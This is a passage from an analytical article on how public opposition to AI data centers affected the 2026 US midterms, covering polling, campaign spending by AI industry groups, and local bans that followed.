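Some officials changed their position on data centers before voters could punish them. Abbott and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more skeptical as the election approached, according to Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser whom Mills quotes. Mamo took this as a sign of public pressure but said he had not seen their internal polling. R. Douglas Arnold's theory predicts that officials will anticipate voters' reactions in this way. Abbott still lost, while Shapiro won another term. Party and national mood probably mattered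 more than their late changes of position, and Abbott's record in office may also have made his change harder to believe.

Two broader comparisons of candidates point in opposite directions. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) reports Newsweek's finding that the lawmakers who had most strongly supported faster data center development were the most likely to lose re-election. But if most of those lawmakers were Republicans, many would have lost anyway in such a bad year for their party. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, and suggests that the ads no longer set Democrats apart because Republicans had also turned against data centers. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more likely to run the ads. Without adjusting for party and for how competitive each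 race was, neither comparison shows how data centers affected the vote.

### How many votes AI moved

In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial (23 percent) or major (33 percent) factor in their vote for Congress. In the Associated Press voter poll, about a quarter called AI data centers crucial. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most crucial issue.

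Far fewer voters chose data centers or AI when pollsters asked for the single most important issue. TrueDot, a polling firm, surveyed 1,952 registered voters just before the election, and 3 percent named data centers as the most important issue in their vote, ranking the topic 14th out of 15. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low number. But an NBC poll in October also got 3 percent when it asked about the most important issue facing the country. Brent Buchanan, the founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the options in its post-election survey, at 1 percent.

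TrueDot also ran an experiment that helps explain the gap, randomly splitting its sample in half. It asked the first half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It asked the second half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In the second half, 33 percent of all respondents said data centers had influenced their vote.

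Respondents were randomly assigned one of the two versions, so the two halves should have held almost the same opinions. With about 976 people in each half, the sampling error on the difference is around 4 points, so the wording must have caused most of the 24-point gap. Asking "how much" assumes there was some influence, and "some" is an easy answer for a person who dislikes data centers but would have voted the same way regardless. A yes-or-no question lets that person say the issue didn't change their vote.

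The lower figure may be too low, because a voter whom data centers influenced slightly might answer no when the only choices are yes and no. But NBC's question, like the first version, let voters rate the issue on a scale. If that wording inflated NBC's result in the same proportion, correcting for it would lower the 56 percent to about 32 percent. NBC's respondents also rated other issues highly. About 90 percent called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89 percent the cost of living, 74 percent the war with Iran and 73 percent immigration enforcement.

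Asking voters to name only one issue, by contrast, undercounts concern about data centers. It misses voters who rank them second, and it classifies a man who is furious that a data center might raise his electricity bill as a cost-of-living voter if he describes his concern that way. In October, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked an open question about the country's most important problem, and 22 percent of registered voters said inflation. AI was not among the categories, but some answers about the economy may reflect concerns about AI.

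| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TrueDot, asked "how much" | Data centers influenced their vote a lot or some | 57% |
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| TrueDot, asked yes or no first | Data centers influenced their vote | 33% |
| AP voter poll | AI data centers were crucial | About 25% |
| TrueDot | Data centers were the most important issue in their vote | 3% |
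| Cygnal | AI drove their vote | 1% |

None of these questions measures how many people changed their vote, but a rough calculation can suggest the size of the effect. In the *National Pre-election Study* (2026), a survey of 3,915 likely voters in the last week of October, Democrats led the House vote by 53 to 44. If the 3 percent who put data centers first would otherwise have split evenly between the parties, and all of them voted Democratic, the issue added 3 points to the Democratic lead, a third of the total. If three quarters of them voted Democratic, it added 1.5 points.

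People who ranked data centers second or third could add to this, while people who would have voted Democratic anyway reduce it. The effect was probably larger in Ohio, which had 21 of the 47 local measures, and it could have decided a close race, but it is unlikely to have decided control of the House.

### A data center election or a cost-of-living election

*It Was a Data Center Election After All*, published by Reason the day after the vote, argues that data centers, which hardly anyone mentioned in 2024, had become a major factor for most voters, and that Trump was almost alone among national politicians in still praising them. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, also treats the results as a revolt against data centers and the technology industry. In a Hart Research exit poll, Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among voters in battleground areas, according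 to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power, a campaign group that wanted Democrats to run on the issue, published the poll.

Lundry thinks the election was about the cost of living, and that data centers were the part of the problem people could see and vote against. When TrueDot asked what Washington should make its priority in 2027, 38 percent chose the economy, 27 percent grocery costs and 10 percent data centers. Before the election, Democratic and Republican campaign operatives told the New York Post that messages against data centers were performing poorly.

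Lundry's reading fits the vote for Congress better than it fits the local measures, because voters were already angry about prices. In TrueDot's survey, higher electricity bills were the leading worry about data centers, but only 23 percent named them. Harms from AI and strain on the power grid each drew 15 percent, and water use drew 13 percent. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes an April poll suggesting that many Americans care more about how a data center would affect life in their community than about their power bill.

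Many people also wanted a say in the decision. In TrueDot's survey, 28 percent said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, compared with 23 percent who cited the data centers themselves. Buchanan had told RealClearPolitics in September that voters weren't choosing candidates because they were for or against data centers, "but they are concerned about being listened to". That would explain why Wilmington's voters overturned the rezonings after the developer's deal had collapsed.

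These explanations matter for accountability because each calls for a different government response. If people mainly fear higher bills, a rule making data centers pay for their own power lines might satisfy them. If they object to the building or to how officials approved it, the same rule would leave most of the opposition in place. Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports that Trump's offer of a "data center dividend" appears to have backfired, which suggests that money alone won't end the opposition. Disaster relief checks won votes for the president's party, but the families who received them hadn't been asked to accept the disaster in exchange.

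### Bills and jobs

Higher bills gave voters a more immediate complaint than lost jobs did. According to Consumer Reports, about 80 percent of people who had lived in the same home for three years said their electricity bill had gone up, and one American in five had cut back on groceries to pay it. In a University of Houston poll, 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their bill. The actual effect depends on who pays for the new power plants and lines, but the expectation of higher bills gave voters a clear way to connect data centers and their bills to the officials who approved both.

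Fear for jobs was also common, but in the campaign it rarely led people to demand something of a particular official. Mamo said young union members in Michigan were anxious about the careers they were beginning. Some people feared spending years learning a skill, and going into debt for it, only to find that AI had eliminated the jobs. Asked what was behind voters' anger, Mamo said they "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" and felt that the world was slipping out of their control.

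Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, reports a September survey by Navigator Research in which 16 percent of Americans named AI as a policy priority. That was more than twice the share in December, but far below the shares who named the cost of living or jobs. Some who named jobs may have been thinking of AI. Navigator also found that many people trusted neither party to handle AI and data centers, much as NBC had found in the spring.

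Some people may have turned against data centers because they employ few workers. In Buchanan's focus groups, participants described them as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". People in a town that lost a car plant could therefore see the closure and a new data center as connected, even though the data center did not cause the closure. In Janesville, Wisconsin, residents voted to require a public vote before a data center costing more than $450 million could be built on land where General Motors once made cars.

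### Campaign money

Leading the Future, a political network that favors lighter regulation of AI, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025. Its supporters include Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. An opposing group, Public First Action, campaigns for AI safeguards. The AI company Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was giving the group $20 million.

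The groups associated with Leading the Future supported candidates from both parties. Nick Penniman, who founded the reform group Issue One, said the industry's aim was to "play both sides of the aisle" so that any regulation would be weak. If this strategy works, voters will have no real alternative on AI policy.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that political groups favoring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. Counting wins and losses is a poor measure of either side's influence, though, because a group can raise its success rate by giving to candidates who are already likely to win.

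Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, according to the firm AdImpact, almost four times what Leading the Future had announced at its launch. Democrats outspent Republicans on these ads by more than three to one. The candidates who ran them were instigators in Arnold's sense. No comparable campaign told voters which politician to blame when an employer left a job unfilled.

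### Policy since the vote

The binding local measures changed policy immediately. Five places adopted full bans and twelve adopted partial ones, by Ballotpedia's count, and Wilmington's land went back to its old zoning. Nine of the measures in that count were advisory, so officials can still ignore them. Two more measures in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota, were due for a vote in December. Within about a week of the midterms, Newsweek reported that more cities were moving to ban data centers.

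*Before Breaking Ground*, a guide for local governments from the Federation of American Scientists, reviewed 42 local ordinances and ballot measures on data centers, 33 of which passed in 2026. The sample is not exhaustive, but it suggests that councils were responding to public anger without waiting for a referendum.

States are the most likely source of broader rules. Besides the governorships they gained, Democrats won full control of state government in Wisconsin, Minnesota, Pennsylvania, Nevada and Michigan. The Associated Press expects tougher regulation to follow even if Trump stalls a federal crackdown. Hinojosa's promised halt in Texas will be an early test, but Republicans may be able to block parts of her program.

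In congressional races, several Democrats campaigned on restricting data centers or making their operators pay more of the costs. The new Democratic majorities don't take office until January 2027, so these remain promises. Democrats disagree about how far to go. Mamo opposed a national ban, saying some parts of the country want the development.

Almost none of this deals with jobs. All 47 local measures concerned land, size, power, procedure or money for the community. A town that bans data centers can protect its water supply and avoid the noise, but employers there can still buy AI software that runs in another state. The federal proposals that come closest to addressing jobs, Mark Kelly's fund for workers and Ron Wyden's plan for longer unemployment benefits, date from before the election.

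Voters may want more than this. When Cygnal asked people after the election which industries Democrats should crack down on, they named AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. But when Newsweek's moderator asked Mamo how policymakers could respond to workers' fears, he said, "I don't think we have a robust policy response set of answers yet." He mentioned training and rules on AI-related layoffs, but cautioned that officials would struggle to enforce such rules or tell when automation had caused a job loss.
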